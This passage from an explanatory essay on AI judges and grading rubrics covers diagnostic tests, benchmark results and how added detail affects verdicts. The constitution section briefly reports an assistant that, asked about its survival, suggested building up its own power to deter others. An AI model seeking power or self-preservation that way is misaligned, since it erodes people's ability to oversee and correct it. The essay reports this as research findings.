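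Newer judges' scores varied widely on the hard subset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.65 percent, GPT-5.1 scored 72.28 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.04. o3 scored highest, at 84.81, but it had helped to produce the labels. Human annotators who checked 160 cases from the whole benchmark agreed with 85 percent of the labels. Judges near the top may therefore be losing points for correct verdicts, but wrong labels can hardly explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's score.

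Pan and colleagues also varied how the judge worked while keeping the criteria the same. On a sample from both subsets, GPT-4.1 got 63.40 percent right when it checked a whole list of criteria at once and gave its verdicts immediately, 75.47 percent when it checked each criterion in a separate call, and 82.17 percent when it also explained its reasoning before each verdict. A request for reasoning is wording too, but it belongs in the judge's instructions, not in a principle about how the trained model should behave. A developer who saw only the 63.40 percent might have started rewriting criteria that GPT-4.1 could apply fairly well one at a time.

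### A feature the judge cannot detect

A judge can misapply criteria that take no expertise, such as a word limit or a required order of items. Pan and colleagues broke down four judges' accuracy by type of criterion. GPT-4o was right on 79.0 percent of criteria about style and tone, but only 68.7 percent of those about quantity and 61.3 percent of those about order. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reached 94.7 percent on order, and o3-mini reached 88.6 percent on quantity.

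These judges were given the same criteria, so the text was evidently clear enough for some of them. The cause of GPT-4o's trouble is less certain. Language models receive text as tokens rather than words, so they have to count or estimate the number of words. GPT-4o may have been unable to count reliably, or it may have been able to but didn't. Pan and colleagues didn't test this, and the evidence that a judge is unable to detect a feature is weaker than the evidence for the other failures.

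If the judge can't count, rewording the principle will hardly help. "Use at most 100 words" is already about as clear as a sentence can be, and changing it to "Do NOT exceed 100 words" doesn't make the judge any better at counting. A program can count the words exactly, and Pan and colleagues suggest rule-based checks of this kind for criteria about format.

They also found that most of the judges did relatively badly on criteria about topic, overall quality and task completion. They attributed this to the lack of clear standards for judging them. If they are right, developers have good reason to reword these criteria.

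## How can one tell whether the judge or the text is at fault?

Developers who find a wrong verdict know H, the intended verdict, and J, the judge's. To locate the fault they also need R, the competent reader's. They can get R by asking informed people to apply the principle, but that takes time and money, so it makes sense to try cheaper tests first. Here are seven tests, roughly in order of cost:

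| Test | Suggests a judge error if… | Suggests a text error if… |
|---|---|---|
| Read the judge's explanation | it states the rule correctly and then ignores it, or adds a requirement | it follows the rule faithfully to an unwanted verdict |
| Ask the judge to restate the rule, then ask the factual question separately | the rule comes out right and the fact wrong | the fact comes out right, and the judge reads the rule in a way the words allow |
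| Supply the missing fact | the verdict becomes right | the judge uses the fact and the verdict stays wrong |
| Reword the rule without changing its meaning | the verdict changes although people see no difference | one wording helps, and people do see a difference |
| Keep the text and change the judge | a stronger judge reaches the intended verdict | strong judges split over what the rule means |
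| Have informed people apply the text | they reach the intended verdict | they reach the unwanted one, or disagree with each other |
| Try an edit on new cases | it helps only this judge | it helps other judges and people too |

All of these results can mislead, so it helps to know how each one goes wrong.

### Testing one judge

Asking a strong model what is wrong with the text may not be a reliable substitute for the tests, because the model may find faults in sound text. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, tried this with 60 rubrics that experts had written for professional and programming tasks. They damaged copies of each in eight ways, for example by deleting or merging criteria. They then showed Claude Opus 4.8 the 480 damaged rubrics and the 60 originals and asked it to name the fault or answer "none". It was right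 56.7 percent of the time, but it answered "none" for only 18 percent of the originals. It also diagnosed "misaligned" criteria about three times as often as they occurred.

Some of the originals may really have had flaws. Of the 48 rubrics whose weights Aich and colleagues could check, 10 gave more weight to criteria that a panel of simulated experts considered less essential. But wrong weights weren't among the eight faults Claude could choose from, so they explain little of the result. If a developer asks such a model whether a principle caused a wrong verdict, it will probably answer yes whatever the real cause.

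Aich and colleagues did better with a simple statistical classifier, which identified the damage 75.0 percent of the time from 17 measurements of each rubric. However, the classifier compared each damaged rubric with its intact original, and a developer with a suspect principle has no intact version. The classifier also was not tested on recognising sound rubrics.

The judge's explanation of a single verdict is more useful, and developers often have it already. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives several examples. One criterion required parameterised tests, which run the same test on several inputs instead of repeating it in near-identical copies. GPT-5.4 passed code that contained some parameterised tests, ignoring the repetitive ones beside them. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described GitHub's filters for public-code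 matches because it didn't call the filters a necessary safeguard, which the criterion hadn't asked for. Dropping a requirement and adding one are both signs of judge error, because a competent reader would do neither.

A judge's explanation can also show that the text is at fault. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) tested models against their developers' published guidelines for model behavior, including OpenAI's Model Spec. One statement in the Model Spec tells the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to avoid advice that could injure someone if improper, to disclaim expertise and to give generic advice. Most models scored badly on this statement. The judges' explanations showed that they had failed answers for giving CPR instructions.

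Ahmed and colleagues blame both the judges, for following the narrow wording over its spirit, and the wording itself. The wording seems the bigger problem here, because a careful reader who applied those sentences would struggle to approve step-by-step CPR instructions, which OpenAI presumably wants in an emergency. Without the explanations, the low scores would have suggested that the models don't try to prevent harm.

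The judge's explanation may not be the real reason for its verdict. Developers can check it by questioning the judge. In the case of the tenfold dose, they would ask what "accurate about medical risk" requires, then ask in a separate prompt, without showing either answer, how much of the medicine is safe. If the judge explains the principle well but gets the dose wrong, it lacks knowledge. If it gets the dose right but takes the principle to favour whichever answer lists the most risks, the principle may be unclear.

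Restating a principle correctly is, by itself, weak evidence that a judge can apply it. A judge can repeat "at most 100 words" perfectly and still be unable to count words. It may also recall a fact when asked directly but fail to use it when comparing two polished answers.

Separating the facts from the rule is most informative when the judges agree on the facts. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports such a case with essays for the Thai bar exam. Three human examiners and three AI judges agreed on which citation a candidate had left out, but not on which band of marks such an answer belonged in. In all three contested cases, one examiner took the strict reading, the other two took the generous one, and the AI judges landed in between. The marking regulation didn't cover the situation. Replacing the AI judges would not have settled the question,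 since qualified examiners disagreed about it too.

If the judge seems to lack a fact, developers can add the fact to its prompt and run the same case again. A corrected verdict suggests that the judge, not the principle, was at fault. But the added fact may reveal the correct verdict. If the prompt says that 40 grams of paracetamol is a dangerous dose, the judge could reject an answer recommending that dose without understanding the principle. A safer test states the daily limit and includes some answers that stay below it, which the judge should still accept.

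A verdict that stays wrong is harder to interpret. The principle may favor the wrong answer, the judge may be unable to do the arithmetic, or the judge may be overriding the fact, as GPT-4o did with the swapped answer keys.

Rewording a rule tests whether the judge responds to its meaning. Two wordings with the same meaning should produce the same verdicts, and a rule with the opposite meaning should usually produce different ones. The two wordings have to be equally strict, because stricter wording alone can make a judge fail more answers.

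*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) examined how much a judge's verdicts depend on the criterion rather than the answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, judged four other small models' answers on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with criteria written by clinicians. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict each verdict from the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on met and unmet criteria, was 80 to 88 percent on new criteria, where guessing would give 50.

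A perfect judge could produce the same result, because small models nearly always fail some hard criteria and a classifier can learn to recognise those criteria. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and ran two more experiments to address it.

In the first test, another model wrote pairs of answers, one that met a criterion and one that violated it. Qwen judged both answers correctly in 37.7 percent of the 493 pairs, judged both wrongly in 17.8 percent, and gave both the same verdict in the remaining 44.4 percent. Random verdicts would give 25, 25 and 50 percent, so Qwen was only moderately better than chance. Some answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, though Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand.

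The second experiment kept the answer the same and reversed the criterion. Qwen's verdict changed for 16.8 percent of Gemma's answers and 32.2 percent of LLaMA's. In nearly all the other cases, Qwen marked the answer as failing both versions of the criterion, which can be correct. If a criterion requires the answer to recommend a drug and its reversal requires a warning against it, an answer that never mentions the drug fails both. The low percentages therefore overstate the problem by an unknown amount, and the experiment with two answers is better evidence of judge error.

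Bagaria and colleagues say their findings aren't due to limited model capacity. But they tested only one judge, with seven billion parameters, and a stronger one might have done much better.

### Changing the judge

Running a stronger judge on the same text takes little effort and is often informative. If the stronger judge rejects the tenfold dose under the same principle, the wording was good enough for a reader who knows the medicine. However, a strong judge can also reach the right verdict when the principle is wrong. Given the principle "prefer the shorter answer", it may still choose the fuller answer because it guesses what the developers meant.

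Four judges that give the same unwanted verdict may provide little more evidence that the text is at fault than one judge would, because they don't make their mistakes independently. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three low-cost language models graded 84 of the rating-scale cases that another judge, Jev, had most confidently got wrong. Their verdicts matched Jev's wrong answer 242 times out of 252 (96.0 percent), and higher-tier models also nearly always repeated Jev's errors. If the errors were independent, about 50.3 percent of the low-cost models' verdicts would have matched, judging by how often each model gave that wrong answer in comparable cases.

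The study suggests that human raters may have followed conventions that the criteria left out, which would be a fault in the text. It also lists other explanations, including similar training and a reluctance to award top marks, and its data can't distinguish between them. It proposes giving the same criteria to untrained people, or giving the judges sample essays for each level, but it didn't run either test.

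Whether the criteria seem to be at fault can depend on which judges the developers try. On one of the study's collections, a set of learner essays, Perplexity's Decider matched the human rating 51.0 percent of the time in one of its modes. With the same criteria, Jev matched it 13.4 percent of the time and the three language models between 14.1 and 29.8 percent, so developers who tried only these judges would have blamed the criteria. The human raters matched one another's average only 51.4 percent of the time, which suggests that the criteria were usable, at least for the Decider. The study doesn't explain the Decider's result. It may have learned the raters' habits in training, in which case an ordinary reader would still find the criteria incomplete.

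A weakness that all judges share can come from either the judges or the text. Pan and colleagues found that all four judges in their breakdown struggled with criteria about the structure of an answer's format and criteria about keeping to a role or persona. They suggest that the format criteria are hard because judges are poor at verifying format, and the persona criteria because it is often unclear whether an answer has stayed in character.

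Disagreement between strong judges is somewhat better evidence against the text. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a model to trade one value against another. It gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole Model Spec and asked whether answers by OpenAI's models complied with it. Of 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48.1 percent as problematic, o3 35.5 percent and Gemini 36.5 percent.

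Any two judges agreed on 67.5 to 76.8 percent of the answers, or 72.3 percent on average. Some of that agreement is luck, and a statistic called kappa corrects for it:

κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

P is the observed agreement, here 0.723, and E is the agreement expected by chance. The judges flagged 40 percent of answers on average. Two judges that flagged answers at random at this rate would both flag 16 percent and both pass 36 percent, so E is 0.52. Kappa is then (0.723 − 0.52) / 0.48, or 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is low for three strong models given the same document.

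Zhang, Sleight and colleagues checked the judges' disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations rather than oversight. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude failed it on the grounds that leaving out established theories is factually inaccurate. The Model Spec apparently doesn't settle whether an omission can be inaccurate, so the text seems to be at fault here.

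Another of their examples is less clear. A user asked for a bank's loan-assessment algorithm, and the model explained that it had no access to one and offered a simplified teaching example. Claude accepted this answer, but o3 classed it as financial advice and failed it for lacking a disclaimer. The rule on disclaimers could be more precise, but an informed reader could equally conclude that o3 misapplied it, since the answer didn't advise anyone about a loan.

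The requests were also unusually hard tests of the Model Spec, because the researchers designed them to set values against each other. A kappa of 0.42 on such cases is weak evidence of how clear the document is on ordinary ones.

The same study offers another way to find errors in the text: look for requests where models trained on one specification behave very differently and all still break it. If varied answers all fail, perhaps no answer can pass. OpenAI's five models all failed on 0.7 percent of the requests where they differed least and 9.7 percent of those where they differed most. These figures rest on a majority vote of three judges. If one judge's objection is enough, the 9.7 percent becomes 49.4 percent. Developers who use this method will therefore find about five times as many apparent flaws in the same specification under the looser rule.

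### Asking people to apply the text

To measure R rather than guess at it, developers need people. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, did this on a small scale, as part of a study that varied the judge and the text separately. RubricBench contains 1,147 pairs of answers with a known better answer in each. Experts wrote a rubric for each request, usually of four to six yes-or-no items, without seeing the answers. Seven judges then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the experts' rubric. These are their accuracies in percent:

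| Judge | No rubric | Self-written rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

With the same rubrics, written by human experts, GPT-4o-mini scored 73.4 percent and Gemini-3-Flash 85.3. The text was identical, so the 11.9-point difference is due to the judge. Replacing the self-written rubrics with the experts' rubrics added 26.7 points for GPT-4o-mini and 27.3 for Gemini-3-Flash, more than twice the difference between the two judges. With the experts' rubrics, the other six judges all scored between 82.5 and 85.3, so the choice among them hardly mattered.

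The gain of 27 points doesn't yet prove that the self-written rubrics contained text errors. The judge may have been weak, and a good rubric can make up for that by including points the judge would have missed. For example, one user wanted Java code to convert every possible SQL database query for MongoDB, a different kind of database. The experts' rubric requires the answer to admit that covering all cases is impossible, so even a judge that hadn't noticed this can check for it.

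Zhang, Zhou and colleagues therefore asked two people experienced in evaluating language models to judge 100 of the pairs, once with the experts' rubrics and once with rubrics that Gemini had written. Gemini judged them under the same conditions:

| Who applied the rubric | Human-written rubric | Gemini-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

In RubricBench, people scored 92 percent when they judged answers with the experts' rubrics and 61 percent with Gemini's. They were clearly capable of judging the answers, so the lower score points to errors in the text, which was the larger fault here.

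Even with these figures, we can't tell how often the judge erred. With the human-written rubrics, people missed the intended verdict on 8 pairs in 100 and Gemini missed it on 17. If we take the people's verdicts as R, there were 8 text errors, though some of these may be slips or wrong labels. Because a text error and a judge error on the same pair cancel, Gemini may have departed from the people's reading on as few as 9 pairs or as many as 25. Developers can find the exact number only by comparing the two sets of verdicts pair by pair.

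The model-written rubrics failed mostly because they contained the wrong criteria. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared five methods of generating rubrics and found that they recovered between 26 and 54 percent of the experts' items, while 54 to 76 percent of the items they produced matched nothing in the experts' rubrics. In one example, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric rewards an answer that asks for the rate, but the model-written rubric rewards correct arithmetic, so the winning answer was one that assumed a rate of 3 percent. On safety questions, Gemini-3-Flash scored 25.3 percent with its own rubrics and 91.3 percent with the experts', which specify when the right answer is a refusal.

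Adding rubric items helped only when people had written them. Gemini-3-Flash's score rose from 75.4 percent with two randomly chosen human-written items to 85.3 percent with eight, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 64.5 to 72.7 percent. With model-written items, GPT-4o-mini fell from 48.0 percent with 4 items to 46.8 percent with 32, and Gemini stayed at about 57 percent. Having the models revise their rubrics made almost no difference.

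The 27-point gap probably wouldn't carry over to a specification that people have worked on for months, because models wrote the faulty rubrics here. The pairs were also deliberately difficult. In many of them, the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident, which is why some judges scored below 50 percent without a rubric. A good rubric could therefore improve scores more than it usually would.

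Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also read the judges' explanations for errors that remained when the judges used the experts' rubrics. They describe four ways judges fail to apply a correct rubric.

- A judge treats a requirement as optional. One rubric required a complete replacement for a function that places planets. The judge wrote that answer B failed this requirement, then chose B for its better explanation.
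- A judge changes the priorities. One rubric required a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. The judge noted that neither answer named an NFL player, then counted items and chose the answer that met four out of five.
- A judge invents a tie-break. Two answers about drinking water met every item, and the judge preferred one for fitting better with "healthy hydration practices".
- A judge won't reject both answers. In the database case, one answer didn't compile and the other left the conversion logic as comments. The judge chose the one that compiled, although the rubric implied that neither was acceptable.

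Only the planet example is plainly a judge error. When both answers meet every item, a competent reader can't use the rubric to choose between them, so the missing tie-break is a fault in the text. The experiment also required every judge to answer A or B, with no option to declare a tie or reject both. In the quarterback case, the quoted requirements don't rank one failure above another, and many careful people would have counted items too. Reading a judge's explanations is a good test, but the reader has to ask what a person would have done with the same text and the same permitted answers.

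### Trying the edit on new cases

Developers can use a rewrite to test whether the judge or the text was at fault. They have to set some cases aside before editing, because the rewrite might fit only the examples that prompted it, as seems to have happened with the prompt tuned on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Developers also need to know the intended verdict in each new case. It would be less work to check only whether several AI judges agree more after the edit, and *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested this shortcut. Its procedure finds the rubric clauses on which judges disagree most and clarifies them without using human labels. The study compared the result with the original rubric and with a version in which the same number of other clauses had edits of the same kind. Clarification increased the judges' agreement with one another, but not with people. Developers who looked only at agreement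 among the judges would have counted the edit as a success.

In the most informative version of this test, the original judge, a stronger judge and a few informed people all apply both the old and the new wording. If all of them do better with the new wording, the old text was probably unclear. If only the original judge improves, the edit is a patch, and the people's unchanged verdicts suggest that it did not distort the meaning in the cases tested. If the judge improves while the people get worse, the edit has moved R away from H, as "prefer the shorter answer" did. The sample has to be large enough to tell these outcomes apart. On 40 cases, a rise from 70 to 80 percent is a difference of only four verdicts, which could easily be luck.

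## When does more detail help a weak judge?

An edit that developers make for the sake of a weak judge can still be a good edit. Suppose the judge keeps passing the tenfold dose, and the developers consider three additions to "prefer the answer that is accurate about medical risk":

- "An answer that overstates a risk is inaccurate too."
- "The maximum adult dose of paracetamol is 4 grams a day."
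- "Prefer the answer that advises the user to see a doctor."

The added sentence about overstated risks states the developers' intention more fully, which improves the text for all careful readers. Some would already have understood "accurate" to rule out overstating risks, but others might have thought that too much caution does no harm.

The sentence about paracetamol supplies a fact. It helps a judge that didn't know the limit without changing what the developers want, because informed readers already applied the limit. A procedure such as "Multiply the single dose by the number of doses a day" can help in the same way, because a competent reader would take that step without being asked.

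The sentence about doctors introduces a proxy criterion, an easily seen feature that stands in for the desired quality. Good medical answers often refer people to a doctor, so the judge may choose correctly more often. But an answer with the tenfold dose and a referral now beats an answer with the right dose and no referral.

A single rubric can contain all three kinds of detail. One of the medical questions that Gunjal and colleagues used for training is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The rubric includes the formula, which is a procedure, and the figure of 150, which is a fact. It also requires an explanation of why the first dose is only partial, which makes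 clear that a bare number isn't enough. Another item, with the same "important" label as the one about the partial dose, requires the answer to incorporate the patient's pH, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate readings. The formula uses none of these, so repeating them shows little more than that the model read the question. An answer could repeat all three and still recommend 780.

### Does a capable judge need less detail?

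Kundu and colleagues provided early evidence that capable models can work from very general principles. They wanted to discourage an assistant from expressing five traits: desire for power, desire for self-preservation, desire for self-replication, risk-seeking, and insistence on its own identity. Their detailed constitution had four principles for each trait, while their general one had nine principles, all variations on choosing what is best for humanity.

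A judge with 175 billion parameters applied each constitution to the same questions and pairs of answers. Kundu and colleagues used its verdicts to train preference models of five sizes, from 6.4 to 175 billion parameters. They tested the models on nine sets of questions, most with 1,000 items, and counted how often each model scored the harmless answer above the risky one.

At 175 billion parameters, the general constitution did almost as well as the detailed one on some traits and slightly worse on average. It did worst on insistence on identity, where the preference model chose the harmless answer nearly 60 percent of the time. Below that size, the general constitution hardly worked. The detailed constitution also worked much better at 175 billion than at 52 billion, though the 52-billion model could already handle some simpler traits, such as desire for survival.

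This experiment doesn't show whether a small judge could have applied "do what's best for humanity", because the same large judge read the principles every time and only the preference models trained on its verdicts varied in size. The general constitution was also more specific than that phrase. Several of its nine principles contrast the good of humanity with the AI's own interests, which is an obvious hint about the traits being tested.

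Kundu and colleagues also trained assistants, including one on 97,706 comparisons made under the general constitution and an equal number of human comparisons for helpfulness. Crowdworkers found it about as helpful and nearly as harmless as an assistant trained with the 2022 principles. It also did better when asked about protecting something essential to its survival. It replied that its role was to serve humanity, not to ensure its own survival, while the assistant trained with the 2022 principles suggested, among other things, building up its own power to deter others.

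A general principle may therefore cover cases that a list of specific harms leaves out. But the two assistants' preference models were also trained on different questions. The questions for the general constitution were about traits like these, so the wording alone can't explain the result.

Capable judges plausibly need less detail of some kinds. A capable judge can work out that an AI that craves power would be bad for humanity, so the developers needn't write that down. It can probably also supply the safe dose of paracetamol. But however capable it is, it can't deduce which of several reasonable policies the developers chose. Whether an assistant may claim an identity of its own is one such choice. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the general constitution did poorly on this trait because it has only a tenuous connection to what is good for humanity. They conclude that detailed constitutions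 still give finer control over specific harms.

Newer results also suggest that strong judges still benefit from detail. In RubricBench, the experts' rubrics added 25 points even for Gemini-3-Pro. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, compared judges with and without rubrics on the work of research agents, which are AI systems that search for sources and write long reports. They introduced one small fault into a report or the reasoning that led to it, for example by swapping two citation numbers in a report. A judge then scored both versions and was counted as correct only if it gave the original the higher score.

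Without a rubric, the judge gave one overall score. With a rubric, it scored several qualities separately, such as relevance and factuality, and the researchers averaged the scores. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts when judges worked through the material piece by piece:

| Judge | Reports: no rubric | Reports: rubric | Reasoning: no rubric | Reasoning: rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
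| Qwen3-8B | 25.4 | 34.0 | 25.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.6 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.8 | 55.3 | 56.4 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 | 56.9 | 55.7 | 55.4 |

On reports, the rubric added about 8 points for the two Qwen judges, 20.5 for GPT-5.4 and 33.7 for Gemini. Wang and colleagues conclude that rubrics help most when the judge is strong enough to apply them. But when judges read a whole report at once, Qwen3-32B gained the most, 25.0 points, and GPT-5.4 gained only 6.0.

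Some of the improvement may also come from the scoring method. A tie, such as 8 out of 10 for both versions, counts as a miss, which probably explains why many results are far below 50 percent. Averaging several scores produces fewer ties. A judge that guessed at random and never tied would be right about half the time, so Gemini's rise from 23 percent without a rubric to 57 percent with one is less impressive than it looks.

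On reasoning, the rubric lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 12.9 points but barely changed GPT-5.4's and Gemini's. The prompt without a rubric already named much the same qualities here, so the rubric added little except the demand for separate scores. Wang and colleagues think this demand overloads a weak judge, which has to follow a long record, distinguish similar faults and score each consistently.

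### Do small judges gain the most?

Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped judges of every size to prefer the better of two answers, and helped smaller judges most. They took answers to HealthBench questions that practitioners had approved, and made a worse version of each. The judges scored both versions from 1 to 10, with or without a rubric for that question.

The researchers also trained models with judges of different sizes, so the evidence doesn't depend on grading alone. The trained models scored 0.250 to 0.279 when the judges had rubrics and 0.220 to 0.254 when they didn't. The largest gain, 0.047, came with a seven-billion-parameter judge. It had been the weakest without a rubric, but with one it nearly caught up with the larger judges.

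The two studies most likely disagree because their rubrics contained different things. Each of Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics described what a good answer to one particular question should contain. The judge of the bicarbonate answer could look for "about 150" without knowing how to treat acidosis. Wang and colleagues' rubrics named general qualities, so the judge still had to find the fault. One of their examples changed "selenate" to "selenite" in a sentence about fertiliser. Asking for a separate factuality score may make a judge look harder at that sentence, but the judge still has to know which compound is right. If the rubric had named selenate, a small judge could have caught the error by comparing two words.

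Stronger models wrote Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics from reference answers, so the small judges were getting help from a better-informed source. This wasn't the only reason the rubrics worked, though. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on HealthBench questions and varied what the judge saw:

| What the judge had | Trained model's score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
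| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, made without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, made from the reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric added 12.0 points, and a rubric written without the reference answer added 8.1. Rubrics written by a model with only seven billion parameters still led to a score of 31.9 percent, though that model probably knew little that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, did not. Splitting one vague judgment into several specific questions therefore seems to help by itself.

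HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which may favor models trained on rubrics. Training with rubrics improved HealthBench scores by up to 31 percent relative to training with a judge's overall ratings. The improvement was up to 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

Gunjal and colleagues also varied the amount of detail in the rubric. Models trained on only the essential items scored 34.9 percent, and those trained on the full rubric scored 37.2 percent. Leaving out the items about pitfalls made no difference. The researchers suggest that a model writing a rubric has trouble predicting which mistakes will matter. Developers who have just seen a wrong verdict know of at least one such mistake, so their additions might work better, though this experiment can't confirm it.

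When Gunjal and colleagues gave the judge the same list of criteria for every question, with items such as "response is concise", the trained models did worse than with question-specific rubrics. The researchers think the list missed what each question required. A specification is also the same for every question, so developers should expect smaller gains from adding detail to it.

### Finding the details that matter

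Added detail can make a judge worse, even when it looks plausible. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B write criteria and then use them to choose between two answers. They tested the models on 350 pairs from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. When the models wrote criteria from the request alone, both did worse than with no criteria.

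In Shen and colleagues' own method, recursive rubric decomposition, a model reads eight sample answers to the request and proposes criteria. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones, because a criterion that most answers meet does little to distinguish them. For example, "explains the method" might become "explains why the method applies here" and "states when it fails". The program discards criteria that overlap and any that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. It stops after 15 rejected proposals, then gives less weight to criteria that tend to agree with one another. On average, the list grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

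| Criteria | GPT-4o, % correct | Llama 3.1 405B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 57.4 |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| Written after reading sample answers | 66.8 | 56.0 |
| Recursive decomposition | 73.3 | 64.8 |

Decomposition added 17.7 points for GPT-4o and 7.4 for Llama. Each judge used criteria it had written itself, so GPT-4o may have gained more because it wrote better criteria or because it applied them better.

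Much of GPT-4o's improvement depended on which model wrote the sample answers it was given. The samples came from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy was 62.3 percent with samples from GPT-4o alone and 72.4 percent with samples from Gemini alone. Shen and colleagues attribute this difference to seeing a different style of reasoning. Gemini's answers may also have contained correct solutions that GPT-4o hadn't found, in which case the criteria were supplying facts it lacked.

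Shen and colleagues also work out mathematically when extra criteria should help. In the simplest case, m criteria have equal weight and are equally reliable. Each has an edge μ, which is how much more often it points to the better answer than to the worse one. The variance of its errors is σ², and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two criteria. Then

chance of a wrong verdict ≤ exp(−Nμ² / 2σ²), where N = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

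N is the effective number of independent criteria. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and N equals m, so every new criterion lowers the upper limit on the error rate. If ρ is 0.2, 7 criteria count as 3.2, 20 count as 4.2, and even thousands would count as less than 5. Restating a criterion therefore adds very little.

The edge also depends on the judge. A word limit may have a large edge when a program checks it and almost none when the judge can't count. A criterion that a judge can't apply adds errors to the total without adding useful information, so a longer list can make a weak judge less accurate even if every item on it is correct.

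Good criteria also helped in training. GPT-4o wrote the criteria, and gpt-oss-120b decided which ones each answer met. On BiGGen Bench, a broad test of open-ended tasks, Qwen3-4B scored 82.8 percent after training with these criteria and 78.5 percent after training with a judge that had none. Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.1 and 66.3 percent, respectively. BiGGen Bench also has criteria for each question, but they differ from those used in training.

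Shen and colleagues warn that too much splitting may also produce proxy criteria, based on stylistic quirks in the sample answers. They concede that their filter can fail where people prefer caution, brevity, honest uncertainty or a refusal. A strong model may be worse than a weak one in these respects, and the filter would then throw out a sound criterion. They recommend turning the filter off or replacing it in such areas, which a specification for an assistant usually has to cover.

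### Would a competent reader accept the addition?

Before adding a detail, developers can ask an informed reader whether the principle already meant it. The reader would probably agree that overstating a risk is inaccurate, and would recognise the paracetamol limit as something they were already using. But they would not accept that whichever answer mentions a doctor is more accurate.

Sometimes an addition surprises a reader even though the developers intend it. For instance, the developers may want the assistant to refuse all questions about doses for infants, which nobody could infer from "accurate about medical risk". In that case, the old text was incomplete, and the developers should add the rule.

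It is best to ask the reader about cases as well as wording, since He and colleagues' annotators narrowly approved the privacy rule that would forbid saying who wrote *Hamlet*. Developers can look for a bad answer that satisfies the addition and a good answer that fails it. For the line about doctors, both take seconds to find. The bad answer gives ten times the right dose but includes a referral, and the good answer gives the right dose without one.

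This check can also show that a true fact needs a qualification. Suppose a principle gives 4 grams a day as the maximum dose of paracetamol. A competent reader knows that this limit is for healthy adults and that 4 grams can be too much for someone with serious liver disease. A weak judge may apply the limit to everyone and pass an answer that recommends 4 grams a day to a patient with cirrhosis. If the developers add "for healthy adults; less with liver disease", the competent reader still agrees with the principle, and the judge is more likely to catch the error.

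## What do extra length and emphasis do to a judge's verdicts?

A longer principle that calls accuracy about medical risk CRITICAL still doesn't specify which dose is safe. But it could change the verdicts, because extra text can affect how a judge applies the rest of a prompt, and forceful wording can make the judge more likely to fail answers, including good ones.

### Do rewritten rubrics work better than plain ones?

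Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, tested whether elaborate grading prompts are worth the trouble. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, had five language models grade four sets of answers that people had already scored, in most cases experts:

- PERSUADE, 235 argumentative essays by school pupils, on a scale from 1 to 6
- HarmBench, 596 responses to harmful requests, from 0 for a refusal to 3 for full compliance
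- BioTAQ, 48 answers to specialised biology questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 items
- TwistDNA, records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a company's interface, from 0 to 6

The judges were Claude 3.5 Haiku and four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the cheaper "mini" version of each. In the simplest of the five methods, a judge received a plain rubric in a single prompt. In the second, another model first rewrote that rubric, adding an expert persona, decision rules, a fixed output format and worked examples. Two other methods split the grading into smaller parts. On the biology benchmarks, the judge checked one item per call, and on the essays and HarmBench, a model broke the rubric into weighted subcriteria. In the last method, a program called DSPy searched for the prompt that gave the smallest error on model-written practice answers.

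The table shows how far the five judges' scores were from the human scores on average, as a fraction of the scale. On HarmBench, an error of 0.1 is 0.3 points.

| Benchmark | Plain rubric | Rewritten | Divided up | Optimised by DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
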